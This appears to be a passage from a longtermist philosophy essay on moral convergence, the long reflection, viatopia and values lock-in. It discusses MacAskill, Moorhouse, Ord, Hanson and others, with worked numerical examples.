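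But a person could also want more and more for herself without limit, such as a collection of galaxies, or could spend the surplus on temples to a god who does not exist. The behaviour of today's rich is weak evidence about whether people would give their surplus away. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which at a 5% return would yield $800 billion a year, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. They add in a footnote that billionaires reinvest most of their income, so giving may be 20% to 50% of what they spend.

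Finally, the few people who look for moral truth might slowly bring everyone else to their views. A reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's summary compares this to a steady tug that can turn an oil tanker. Moorhouse replies that this would happen only if the truer views are also the more persuasive ones, and that some bad ideas may spread better.

### The case against

MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether most people with power would, under reasonably good conditions, come to an accurate understanding of what makes the future good and be strongly motivated to pursue it. They call this "widespread, accurate and motivational convergence". By motivation they mean a wish to do what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Someone who only wants to help the poor lacks it if she would carry on unchanged after learning that something else was better.

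This standard is demanding, and they adopt it because they think a near-best future is a narrow target. If so, agreement on most questions is not enough. Two groups might both want to cure the easily curable diseases first and end extreme poverty next, but later find that pursuing one group's ideal future rules out the other's.

They think present agreement is misleading because it mostly concerns things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as health, wealth and autonomy. Hedonists, who think only pleasure is good for people in itself, and those who think what matters is getting what one wants, both favour curing malaria. With advanced technology, each side could pursue its ideal directly. The hedonists' ideal life might be an undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires, which the other side might regard as worse than an ordinary life.

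People have also done very little reflecting so far, so their views could still move much further apart. Two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions are close together after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles. MacAskill and Moorhouse model reflection as a random walk, in which each view moves in small random steps. The expected distance between two views then grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection leaves them ten times as far apart.

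The model assumes the point in dispute by including nothing that pulls views together. Even a weak pull changes the result. Suppose views vary along one dimension, each random step has a typical size of 1, and each step also removes 1% of a view's distance from the correct answer. The typical gap between two views then settles at about 10, however long people reflect. Without the pull, the gap is about 141 after 10,000 steps and keeps growing. So the question is whether such a pull exists, and whether a gap of 10 is small enough for the views to hit the target.

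Moral truth may be one source of the pull toward agreement. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that realism makes convergence more likely. But a truth that doesn't depend on what we want may be very far from what we want. The draft points out that our preferences depend heavily on the fact that monkeys, rather than bees, lobsters or tigers, developed higher intelligence. It would be lucky if those preferences were close enough to the truth.

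Realists disagree about whether believing that something is right automatically gives a person some motivation to do it. If it does, people may avoid learning what is right, as some of us avoid lectures about giving to charity. *Beyond Existential Risk* describes hypothetical decision-makers who know that a moral argument would change their minds, and so commit their resources in advance or arrange never to hear it. If believing that something is right doesn't automatically motivate people, they may learn what is right and ignore it, as some of us do when we accept that we ought to give to charity but don't. In both cases, a society could be able to learn what is right and still fail to act on it.

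Moral antirealism is the view that there are no mind-independent moral facts. One simple version, subjectivism, holds that an outcome is better, for you, if you prefer it. Accurate convergence would then mean that everyone came to share your present preferences, including your special concern that you yourself not starve. A more plausible version holds that an outcome is better, for you, if you would prefer it after ideal reflection. Accurate convergence would then require different people to reach the same preferences through reflection, with no such facts to guide them.

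MacAskill and Moorhouse think ethics has too many "free parameters" for reflection to bring people to agree. These are points on which a moral view must take some exact position but nothing dictates which. Two people who both became classical utilitarians would still have to agree on what pleasure is, which brains or machines produce it most efficiently, and which experiences are best, including kinds that nobody has ever had. The philosopher Derek Parfit observed that satisfying an intense thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy share no distinctive quality. One reply is that people could agree on whichever experiences attract them most strongly, but many people value experiences that are unpleasant in some ways, such as hard exercise and sad films.

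Some readers answered that after reflection they would want other people to get what those people want, so the differences would not matter much. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a six-year-old's confidence that he and a classmate will be best friends forever, because both people will have changed enormously after so much reflection.

The argument covers both realism and antirealism, but it is stronger if antirealism is true. If realism is true, it shows only that people could fail to follow the truth. How often they would fail is a psychological question that nobody has tested under such conditions. The draft's unnamed author favours a view on which anyone who experiences certain states can see that they are good. On this view, morally motivated people would come to agree if they tried enough experiences. The author adds that the view is almost certainly wrong, and that people who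 don't explore widely could still miss almost all the value.

The argument also gives little reason to doubt a looser kind of agreement. An excerpt from a discussion under *The goal should be to cause the future to be great* predicts a lot of convergence on whether it is bad to enslave people, and less on whether chocolate ice cream is better than vanilla, which individuals can decide for themselves. This seems right about slavery and ice cream. The difficult questions are those that matter as much as slavery and can't be left to individual choice, but on which human intuitions give little guidance, such as how many people there should be and what kinds of minds to create.

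### Choosing how to reflect

A person's idealised values are those she would hold if she were perfectly wise and informed. The idea lets antirealists say that people can be wrong about morality, because a person's present values may differ from her idealised ones. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should pursue something similar, which he called humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Roughly, this is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, insofar as what they wanted would then agree.

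To know someone's idealised values, we have to specify how she would reflect. Lukas Gloor's *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* describes a hypothetical, comfortable retreat with a superintelligent adviser. The person can talk to simulated philosophers, let a copy of herself live as someone of another sex or class, or find out what she would have believed if she had read the same books in a different order. At the end she gives the adviser a precise statement of her values.

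Setting up the retreat already requires many judgments. Years alone might distort her thinking, but any companions she chose would influence her too. She would have to decide whether to trust a version of herself with an enhanced mind. With the outside world on pause, she would no longer feel the urgency that makes some people devote their lives to a cause. Some influences might exploit weaknesses of the human mind, and to her this would feel like learning something. Gloor imagines a novel that converts nearly everyone who reads it, and a sweet so delicious that people give up all their other values for more of it.

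There is no neutral way to make these choices. A procedure that gave her all the facts would still leave open how much weight to give a strong intuition when it conflicts with a simple principle. She could use the procedure she favours now, but she may be torn between several, and some people favour procedures that would never expose them to criticism. Someone indoctrinated by a cult, for example, might sincerely recommend the cult's methods. Using the procedure she would choose after ideal reflection would be circular. Gloor quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who concludes that no hypothetical self can tell you what to value unless you let it, and that "you must actively create yourself".

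Choosing how to reflect is therefore a value judgment. Gloor thinks nobody can avoid such judgments, so someone who feels able to decide how to reflect may reasonably form some moral convictions before reflecting. He still thinks most people should stay fairly open-minded, since past generations confidently accepted practices that we now regard as terrible.

If different runs of the same procedure lead a person to different values, Gloor says that her values are under-defined. The campaigner's credence of 0.40 in T1 might mean that she thinks there is a 40% chance she would accept T1 in every run and a 60% chance she would accept it in none. In that case there is an answer for her to learn, and learning it was worth up to 2.80 in the last section's calculation. But her credence might instead mean that she would accept T1 in 40 runs out of 100, depending on what she happened to read first.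 Then no inquiry could tell her which theory is right for her, and averaging would be a compromise between views that attract her rather than a bet on which is correct. Gloor finds nothing wrong with leaving one's values under-defined, provided one knows what one is doing.

The same problem affects change R, which improves how people reflect. One school might teach children to value consistency and another to trust deep-seated intuitions. Both would claim to improve reflection, but their pupils might reach different conclusions. R's positive scores on all three theories depend on the assumption that it improves reflection in a way that suits all three.

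### Three scenarios

If hardly anyone will converge on the right values, it may seem that the only way to get a good future is to gain as much power as possible and impose one's own. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject this conclusion. They distinguish three scenarios, all under good conditions:

1. Almost no beings with different preferences converge on the same view and act on it.
2. Humans generally converge with one another, but not with aliens or AIs.
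3. A reasonably high fraction of humans, aliens and AIs converge.

Many people believe the second. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it is less likely than the others because, if the target is narrow, the preferences that humans share are too vague to lead everyone to it. Something in the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view, would have to lead people there, and it would presumably lead other thinking beings there too.

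They then compare what one person could achieve in the first and third scenarios. In the first, suppose you have a billionth of all power, and the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you had all the power. (The second fraction is larger because you may be able to influence major decisions or trade with others.) If a lifetime of seeking power increased your share a hundredfold, the future would be worth a millionth of that maximum, a gain of about 0.000001.

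In the third scenario, suppose the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% of the best feasible one. Raising the chance of survival by only 0.001 percentage points would add the same 0.000001, because 0.00001 × 0.10 = 0.000001. Raising the value of surviving futures by slightly more than 0.0001 percentage points would add as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that a person who devotes her life to the problem can add more than that, so she should act mostly as if the third scenario were true.

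Whether she can do so depends on her field. If the chance of survival is 80%, it can rise by at most 20 percentage points, so at most 20,000 people could add 0.001 points each. That many people could conceivably work on threats to humanity's survival, but not everyone who means well could add that much. The calculation also gives the two scenarios equal weight. The table shows how much a person would have to add to the chance of survival to match the gain from seeking power, if she divides her credence between only the first and third scenarios.

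| Credence in broad convergence | Rise in the chance of survival needed, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.009 |
| 1% | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 1 |

At a 10% credence in broad convergence, only about 2,200 people could each add the required amount, and at 1% only about 200 could. The conclusion therefore holds only if this credence is not too small. However, few people could increase their power a hundredfold, so the figure for seeking power is also generous.

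MacAskill and Moorhouse concede in a footnote that the comparison gives a different result for people who are already powerful. Someone who has 1% of all power and could double it would gain at least 0.01 in the first scenario. To gain as much in the third, if she gave both scenarios equal credence, she would have to raise the chance of survival by ten percentage points. So the argument discourages power-seeking mainly among people who could do little harm with it. To object to power-seeking by a head of state who is convinced that nobody else will converge on the right values, we need other arguments, such as that it is unjust to rule people against their will.

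MacAskill also has a second reason, which he and Moorhouse call much more debatable. He expects to care less about what happens on a cosmic scale if the first scenario is true. The draft discusses a stronger version, in which things "really" matter only if realism is true, and the stakes are then thousands or millions of times higher. Its author has some sympathy with this view but says that justifying it would take serious philosophical work. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that realism would not guarantee convergence anyway, for the reasons given above.

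Gloor objects that the second reason has no force for people who already have moral convictions. A runner may train for marathons knowing that sprinters are also athletic, and if she gave up running, it wouldn't comfort her that an ideal form of fitness might exist. Similarly, someone who sets aside a settled moral aim suffers a loss as bad as missing a moral truth would be. Someone without a settled aim loses nothing by acting as if there were a truth to find, so the second reason is better advice for them.

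Scenario 2 may also deserve more weight than it gets. The argument against it depends on only a narrow range of futures being nearly as good as possible. If a common-sense utopia is nearly as good as a future can be, ordinary human agreement might be enough to reach it, and keeping humans rather than AIs in control could matter a great deal.

If we accept that reflection would bring people to agree, we have reason to remove obstacles to agreement, such as an early lock-in of values or ideas that spread because they discourage doubt. We also have reason not to spread one doctrine, since people would eventually accept a good doctrine anyway and a bad one would hinder agreement.

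### How good is the future likely to be?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill put the expected value of the future, given survival, at less than 1% of what it could be. He moved closer to 10% after hearing some of the arguments above, then settled on 5% to 10% after analysing them in more depth. He raised his estimate mainly because a minority with good values might be able to bargain with everyone else, not because he believes most people will agree.

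The difference affects priorities. An earlier calculation assumed an 80% chance of survival and a value of 10%, and the table repeats it with two lower values.

| Value of a surviving future | Gain from removing every threat to survival | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 79.2% | 396 |
| 5% | 1% | 76% | 76 |
| 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |

Under all three estimates, improving the future offers more to gain than securing it, but the ratio between the two gains is about ten times smaller in the last estimate than in the first. These estimates do not show how much a campaign could achieve.

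*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* argues that by MacAskill's own reasoning the figure could be far lower. He and Moorhouse model the value of the future as a product of many factors, each between 0 and 1. If there were 100 independent factors that averaged 0.63, the product would average about 10^−20. But this assumes that getting one factor right doesn't make us more likely to get the others right, and convergence would make them go right together. If there were a 5% chance that people would find the correct view and act on all of it, the average would be about 5% no matter how many factors there were. So an estimate of 5% to 10% is roughly an estimate of the chance that people will find the correct view and act on it.

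The critic also objects that the model leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. This is a serious omission, and MacAskill acknowledges that his estimate sets aside the risk of suffering on an enormous scale. Suppose that 6% of surviving futures are as good as possible, 93% are worth almost nothing, and 1% contain so much suffering that they are worth −300% of the best possible value. The average is then 3%, and it would be zero if the worst futures were twice as bad. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse explains that he and MacAskill left out these futures to keep the argument focused, not because they think they are very unlikely.

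He also warns that a low percentage need not mean a bleak future. A future worth only 0.001% of the best feasible one could still be vastly better than the present, and its joy and freedom would be just as real.

Another participant in the thread doubts that it makes sense to aim for the best feasible future at all. Since MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect that humanity will probably not reach it, this participant would rather help society improve reliably from wherever it is. On this view, the main question about a change in values is whether it makes the next change more likely to be for the better.

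## Protecting reflection or fixing particular values

Someone who wants each change in values to make the next one better can spread the values she now thinks best and trust the people who adopt them to do good. Or she can strengthen the conditions under which people revise their values, such as open debate and good schools, and let them reach their own conclusions. The campaigner's change D, which spreads a doctrine, and her change R, which improves how people reflect, are small versions of these policies.

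### The dispute over moral advocacy

Moral advocacy means trying to get more people to hold particular values. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, argued for it in *Values spreading is often more important than extinction risk* (2013). He considered promoting the wish to create "utilitronium", matter arranged to produce as much happiness as possible. He thought promoting this wish was more valuable than reducing the risk of extinction, because fewer people worked on it and values seemed easier to change than humanity's chances of survival.

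The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed two months later in *Against moral advocacy* (2013). He finds it far-fetched that anyone could change society's values in the long run, but he mainly argues that success would not be particularly desirable. In Tobias Baumann's later summary, Christiano argues that spreading values is often a zero-sum game, because if we spread our values, other groups will spread opposing ones and nothing changes overall.

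An example with invented figures shows the problem. Two groups with opposed values can each spend their money on advocacy or on a project both value, such as preventing pandemics. Advocacy is worth +4 to the group that does it and −4 to the other. Each group's contribution to the shared project is worth +2 to both. The table shows what one group gets from each combination of choices.

| | The other group advocates | The other group funds the shared project |
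|---|---|---|
| Advocate | 0 | +6 |
| Fund the shared project | −2 | +4 |

Each group does better by advocating, whatever the other does. But if both advocate, both get 0 when they could have had 4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Tomasik later added a note to his essay on his site Reducing Suffering, rejecting the essay insofar as it encourages people to act selfishly in such dilemmas. He still defends helping people discover what they really care about through arguments and thought experiments, which he thinks everyone should welcome.

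Baumann (2017), in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, accepts less of Christiano's argument, replying that values are almost never exactly opposite, since nobody wants to minimise total welfare. In the example, if advocacy reduced the other group's payoff by only 1 instead of 4, two advocating groups would get 3 each, nearly as much as the 4 from cooperating. If advocacy increased the other group's payoff by 1, they would get 5 each, and advocacy would be better for both. Baumann thinks that spreading altruism is close to the last case, because hardly anyone minds if other people become less selfish.

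He also thinks advocates can achieve a lot without converting most people. Even societies that care fairly little about farm animals require slaughterhouses to stun them before slaughter, which prevents a large part of the suffering. And advocacy doesn't depend on a detailed forecast, because people with better values can find useful things to do in many different futures. But he worries that advocacy can backfire. Anti-gay campaigning by the Westboro Baptist Church may have produced more gay rights activists, and many animal rights advocates want to preserve wilderness, where he believes wild animals suffer greatly.

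Baumann says advocacy has two effects. It gives people arguments that move them towards the view they would hold after reflection, and it simply promotes the advocate's own view. He thinks only the promotion could be uncooperative, and that even promotion helps by giving people more views to choose from. But he concedes that people often keep the values they encountered first, or those of people they respect. Early promotion can then permanently win over people who would otherwise have reached a different view, which is a loss to everyone else.

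A campaigner can test her methods by asking whether she would accept her opponents using them. Publishing an argument passes this test, but running schools where children hear of only one doctrine does not. Teaching a doctrine subject to later review passes only if the review is real.

### Why people who disagree might protect reflection together

In 2018 William MacAskill was looking for a goal that people with very different ideas of the best future could all support. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's interviews on the subject and several other statements of the idea. His list includes greater intelligence, better knowledge of the world, more empathy, more time and more cooperation, each of which he thinks is good on nearly any moral view if nothing else changes. R's scores of +3, +3 and +2 reflect the same idea. The condition that nothing else changes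 matters because greater intelligence also makes cruel people more dangerous.

Protecting reflection also lets society use what people learn later. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who was brilliant and morally serious but justified slavery on the ground that some people could not live well without it. If an admirer in ancient Athens had permanently fixed Aristotle's conclusions, she would have fixed his defence of slavery too. If she had instead spread his habit of examining opinions critically, later readers could have used it to criticise his views. This favours R over D, though an organised campaign against slavery took more than two thousand years to appear, so the habit was not enough by itself.

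A third advantage of protecting reflection is that opponents can agree to it. A religious conservative and a secular liberal will not fund each other's campaigns, but both may support fair debate because each expects to win. As with Lloyd's market agents, at least one of them is mistaken. Support for open debate may therefore weaken as the likely result becomes clear, which is a reason to agree on its rules early.

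### The long reflection

Toby Ord set out the best-known proposal in *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's survival. As *What is existential security?* quotes him, humanity should first reach a state in which the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy its potential is low and stays low. It should then enter the long reflection, a stable period in which people work out what kind of future is best, and try to achieve that future only afterward.

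Ord suggests spending centuries or more on this reflection. MacAskill spoke of ten thousand years in one interview and perhaps a million in another. He compared the ten thousand years to a few minutes of thought before choosing a career, because humanity may last for billions of years. Ten thousand years out of a billion is the same proportion as seven hours out of an 80-year life.

MacAskill imagines perhaps 10 billion people, with far more knowledge than we have, debating what is valuable before settling other stars or committing civilisation to any one plan. When a reader asked how anyone could make all of them take part, MichaelA answered that this would be unnecessary, and that many people would contribute indirectly by keeping the economy going. Ord compares this period of reflection to the Renaissance, whose intellectual projects spanned several centuries while ordinary life continued.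 He thinks humanity could act before reaching a final answer, as long as people were confident enough in the broad shape of their aim before each step they might be unable to undo.

MacAskill would use AI systems to supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, but would leave judgments about right and wrong to humans, at least at first. He leans towards moral realism, yet he thinks it would be reckless to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it. He also accepts that reflection might not end in agreement, in which case part of civilisation might pursue art and ordinary flourishing while another part pursued pure bliss.

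Ord's guiding principle for the period is to minimise lock-in. Taken literally, this has the odd consequence that we would preserve more options by ruling out any that would close off all the others, such as deliberately causing our own extinction. Ord would rather delay such choices, or require a very large majority for them, than forbid them absolutely, in case people one day find a good reason to choose one.

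The plan depends heavily on making the world safe first, because a small yearly risk adds up. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe at some point during the reflection.

| Yearly chance of catastrophe | 300 years | 10,000 years | 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 10% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% | 1% | 63% |

Suppose that reflection would raise the value of the future from 10% of the best feasible value to 20%, and that humanity would be safe as soon as it spread to other stars. Waiting would then be worth a 10% risk of catastrophe, since 90% of 20 is 18, which is more than the 10 expected without reflection. It would not be worth a 63% risk, since 37% of 20 is only 7.4. Waiting for centuries, as Ord proposes, is much safer than waiting for a million years, as MacAskill proposes.

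### Viatopia

MacAskill now prefers the more general idea of a viatopia ("by way of this place"), set out in Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026). A viatopia is a society that has not reached its final form but is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody yet knows what that future would be like. Similarly, a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open. The long reflection is one proposal for a viatopia, though MacAskill no longer assumes it must be long, because superintelligent AI could do a great deal of thinking quickly.

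MacAskill contrasts viatopia with utopianism, which picks an ideal final state and aims for it. He argues that every generation has been confident about its utopia, and that its descendants have found the result appalling. He also contrasts viatopia with what the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism and the philosopher Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one at a time and have no view about where society should end up. MacAskill likes much about this approach, but he thinks it gives too little guidance when several huge problems arrive together and their solutions conflict. For example, we might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases sooner and slowing it down to become wiser and more secure first.

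MacAskill describes a viatopia using an idea from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought, "primary goods". MacAskill's "societal primary goods" would benefit a society whatever future its members were aiming for. He lists material abundance, scientific knowledge and technology, the ability to coordinate to avoid war and other destructive competition, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk.

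A tyranny could use every one of these goods too. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that would help a society steer towards good states and away from terrible ones:

- keeping a wide variety of futures possible
- developing people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values
- organising public deliberation so that better arguments win over time
- designing decision procedures that help people achieve what they value as fully as possible
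- making these arrangements stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them

He calls the list provisional. A footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least 50% of the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. That is a very high bar. If the chance of survival were 80% and surviving futures were worth 5% to 10% of the best on average, the figure today would be 4% to 8%. Even a society that was certain to survive would qualify only if its future were worth, on average, at least half as much as the best.

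Whether any society could reach 50% depends on the question in the last section. If only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best, and people who reflected well would neither agree on it nor reach it by bargaining, a society could meet every condition on MacAskill's list and still not be a viatopia. The list describes better conditions for reflection, but concluding that they put us on track for a near-best future requires a further assumption about where reflection leads.

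One reader of the newsletter objected to the "we" in such proposals, arguing that most people are unwilling or unable to have this discussion and that even the enlightened cannot agree. Another proposed a viatopia "all the way down", in which society only ever gives provisional answers about how to live. This is attractive, but nobody can keep every option open for ever, since people who settle a planet, for example, have to choose a particular way to do it.

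### A power strong enough to stop change

The economist Robin Hanson calls the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea" (*‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, 2021). He argues that many small local choices are correlated, and that within a few decades they add up to social changes that nobody could reverse except at enormous cost. The spread of the car is an example, though not one of his. He thinks that to prevent all such changes for centuries, humanity would need a world government far more intrusive than one that prevented only nuclear war and pandemics. People would get used to a static world of discussion and come to think it ideal. If ending the arrangement required a strong consensus, a small group could block every attempt, and the regime might continue for ever.

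One good reply to Hanson's post, from the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, is that the long reflection could allow changes that are very hard to reverse and forbid only those that are irreversible even in principle. Another participant answered that almost nothing except extinction is irreversible in principle, so we would still have to decide how hard a change can be to reverse before we forbid it. Both points seem right. A workable version would need a short list of forbidden acts, and someone would have to justify each of them.

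In an interview with 80,000 Hours, recorded in February 2026, MacAskill proposed that nobody should settle other star systems before 2100. Ships that leave later may be unable to overtake earlier ones, so the first settlers could gain a permanent advantage. Because few organisations will be able to launch such ships, a government could enforce this rule without supervising ordinary life. In an earlier essay on improving the future, MacAskill suggested a milder treaty clause that would allow travel beyond the solar system only with international agreement.

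Other bans would need far more force. A participant in the discussion of Hanson's post considers treatments that stop ageing. These might change society irreversibly, but governments could hardly fund research on Alzheimer's disease while forbidding anyone to live past 120 until philosophers had finished their work. So the proposal is most practical when a decision would affect the distant future, few people could make it, and nobody urgently wants it now.

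Hanson returns to the subject on his blog, Overcoming Bias, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book. MacAskill fears that, without limits on competition between cultures, the most powerful military ideology would suppress all others. He therefore suggests international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous, much as competition law restrains monopolies. Hanson replies that central powers strong enough to enforce such rules could themselves cause the lock-in MacAskill fears. He also doubts that deliberation by experts has changed values much so far. He points out that firms, cities and nations can last indefinitely while their values change greatly, so AI systems that never die would not necessarily keep the same values.

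If Hanson is right about that last point, unregulated competition is less dangerous and we need a central power less. If he is wrong, we have to compare two risks that nobody can estimate well. A central power is worth having only if it lowers the chance of a permanent tyranny by more than the chance that it becomes one. This is a reason to prefer rules that several governments enforce jointly over a single authority, and a ban on one act over a general power to stop change.

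Some of the disagreement is about values rather than forecasts. Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes a future economy of copied human minds, with little of what most people now care about. One participant would accept even an endless long reflection to avoid that future, while another called that future the better of the two. Showing that a long reflection is feasible would not settle their disagreement.

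### Whether people would reflect well

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, doubts that humanity could become safe enough to begin the long reflection. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, removing nearly all risk would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about settling space, governing the world and enhancing human minds, which are the decisions people were supposed to think about during the long reflection. Humanity therefore cannot follow Ord's order of safety first and reflection second, and people will have to do some of their most important moral thinking in a hurry and under threat.

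Stocker also questions whether a society could sustain such a project for ten thousand years without harming people or the environment, and whether there is a single best future to discover. The second doubt only slightly weakens MacAskill's version, because he already allows for a compromise. A more serious worry is that moral thinking may depend on ordinary life and go badly in isolation from it.

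Larks (2022) develops that worry in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, arguing that war, trade and scarcity reward careful thinking because people who misunderstand the world fare badly. If society removes these pressures, ideas will spread because they are fun to believe, signal good character or help believers demand resources. Without economic growth, people can gain only at each other's expense, and they will use moral arguments as weapons. Larks knows of no great advance that resulted from Japan closing itself off from most of the world under the Tokugawa shoguns. Larks concludes that people should reflect while the economy grows and humanity spreads through space, not beforehand.

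The evidence for this objection is thin. Larks relies on a few examples and admits it is unclear whether a long reflection would forbid growth, and Ord says that progress in most areas would continue. The pressures that Larks praises also have a poor record in ethics. War and trade rewarded slave-trading nations for centuries and gave them no reason to notice they were doing wrong. Still, the objection is a good reason to keep moral debate connected to practical life, and it fits Anderson's view that people learn about moral principles by trying them out.

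People may also need more than extra time to think. *The Long (Self-)Correction* criticises the idea of a long reflection for implying that humans just haven't thought for long enough. It argues that humans themselves are unreliable, and that neither more time nor AI assistants who sincerely help us think would necessarily fix this. When Ord was asked whether a worldwide moral conversation would just look like politics, he agreed that current political debate is very poor. He wants a consensus that people would still accept in a thousand years, and said we would have to try very hard to reach it.

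Lukas Gloor objects to the argument that we should concentrate on survival because our descendants can settle the moral questions and avoid terrible outcomes. He argues that if careful and compassionate people control the future, most terrible outcomes will already have been averted, so the danger lies mainly in futures where such people are not in control.

Suppose careful people control 20% of surviving futures and 1% of those futures turn out terribly, compared with 10% of the rest. The overall chance of a terrible future is 0.2% + 8% = 8.2%. Eliminating the careful people's mistakes would lower it only to 8.0%, while raising their share of futures to 30% would lower it to 7.3%. So Gloor's argument counts against simply surviving and hoping that reflection happens, but it supports work that makes reflection more likely.

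### The rules of reflection favour some values

MacAskill thinks moral views should improve through reason, reflection and empathy, and that a society's high birth rate, economic growth or military strength does not show that its values are better. He favours free speech and would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by politicians. He would also let people move fairly freely between societies, because where they choose to go is some evidence of which society is better.

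These rules are sensible, but they aren't neutral. A community that values large families most loses a way to spread its values. A community that considers obedience to revelation the highest duty may see exposing its children to every argument as a harm. Migration favours societies that are pleasant to live in, whatever else they do. Larks imagines a slightly happier society whose members have no children, but which survives because people move there from a society where people do have children. Counting migrants would rank the childless society higher, although it could not exist without the other.

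Suppose the campaigner adds a theory, T5, on which loyalty to an inherited way of life matters most and R scores −6. If she keeps her other credences in the same proportions, R's average stays positive as long as her credence in T5 is below about 31%. So R can be a good bet for someone who is unsure which theory is right, even though people who are certain of T5 will oppose it.

The choice of who takes part is not neutral either. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think* (Wiblin, 2026), MacAskill says he thinks people with total power are less likely to reflect well, because good reflection tends to come from dealing with others. Wiblin, who interviewed him, adds that people who gain influence or wealth stop getting the disagreement that used to sharpen their ideas. This is a practical reason to spread power widely, but someone who believes in rule by a hereditary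 or religious elite will see that as a decision against their view. *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, a forum essay mentioned in the last section, makes a similar point about people who build AI systems. Even if they leave the choice of values to others, they influence the result by setting the standards for what counts as a human value.

### Entrenching openness

The rules of reflection need protection from people who would abolish them. MacAskill's last condition for a viatopia is that nobody can easily overturn its structures. This leads to what he calls the lock-in paradox, that we have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values.

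MacAskill calls this "lock-out", and his model is the United States Constitution, which fixed a process that can, at its best, experiment and adapt. In their 2026 interview, Wiblin pointed out that fixing an open process is easier if lock-in is easy, but preventing people from fixing an outcome is easier if lock-in is hard, so we need to be lucky in both respects. MacAskill agreed that there was a tension. We could reduce it by making the rules hard but not impossible to change. Ord suggests doing this even for the commitment to avoid catastrophes, also citing constitutions.

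Germany's 1949 constitution went further. It forbids amendments that would remove the protection of human dignity or the principle of democracy, because its drafters had seen a dictator take power partly by legal means. However, its last article allows the German people to adopt a new constitution.

Rules that protect criticism are safer to entrench than most, because people can still gather evidence against them while they are in force. A ban on criticising the state religion, by contrast, prevents people from discovering that the ban is wrong.

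### Who pays for waiting

Stronger reflection can harm people who are alive while it takes place. About 60 million people die every year. If a society could stop ageing but spent 300 years deciding whether it should, about 18 billion people would die in the meantime, and the treatment could have saved most of them. A total utilitarian who expects humanity to last a billion years would accept the wait for a small improvement in the decision, because 300 years is 0.00003% of that time. Hardly anything could justify the wait to someone who counts only how things go for people who exist whatever we do.

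So only some ways of protecting reflection are good on most theories. Better schools, open archives and free debate have few downsides and delay nothing. A pause in major changes has serious downsides on any theory that gives special weight to people now alive, and we can learn nothing about such a pause from R's scores.

Delay also lets existing wrongs continue. Factory farming affects more than 70 billion land animals a year, so it would affect over 700 billion during ten more years of debate. Ord accepts that some ethical questions may be too urgent to leave until the world is safe, and thinks people should look for them while they work on safety. MacAskill likewise imagined humanity dealing with poverty and the other worst problems of the present before the long reflection. The right way to combine the policies seems to be for people to act now against wrongs they are confident about,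 while keeping the doubtful questions open.

### When it is better to fix a value

A ban on slavery is the clearest case for fixing a particular value instead of leaving it to later reflection. The American ban is hard to undo because repealing the Thirteenth Amendment of 1865 would take the same majorities as passing it did, two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states.

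One condition for fixing a value is very high credence that it is right. Hardly any moral theory that people now find plausible permits slavery. By the reversibility test in an earlier section, a review would have to be extraordinarily accurate to improve on the ban on slavery. The campaigner's credence of 0.40 in T1 is far too low to meet this condition for D.

The wrong should also be grave, and mistakenly forbidding it should do little harm. Suppose we are 99% sure that slavery is wrong, and that banning it does 100 units of good if it is wrong and 2 units of harm if it isn't. Suppose a review would lift a right ban 1% of the time and a mistaken ban 50% of the time. On average, the review loses 0.99 units (0.99 × 0.01 × 100) by lifting a right ban and gains 0.01 (0.01 × 0.50 × 2) by lifting a mistaken one. It does about a hundred times as much harm as good, even though it is fifty times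 as likely to lift a mistaken ban as a right one.

Another condition is that later judgment is likely to be worse than present judgment. This was true in the American South. After federal troops withdrew in 1877, white politicians regained control of the state governments, and by the early twentieth century they had taken the vote from most Black citizens. Legislatures like these might well have weakened an ordinary law against slavery. But entrenchment protected only what the words covered. The Thirteenth Amendment has an exception for people convicted of crimes, which southern states used for decades to lease prisoners, most of them Black, to private employers. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbade states to deny the vote on grounds of race, was just as hard to repeal, but southern officials evaded it for most of a century.

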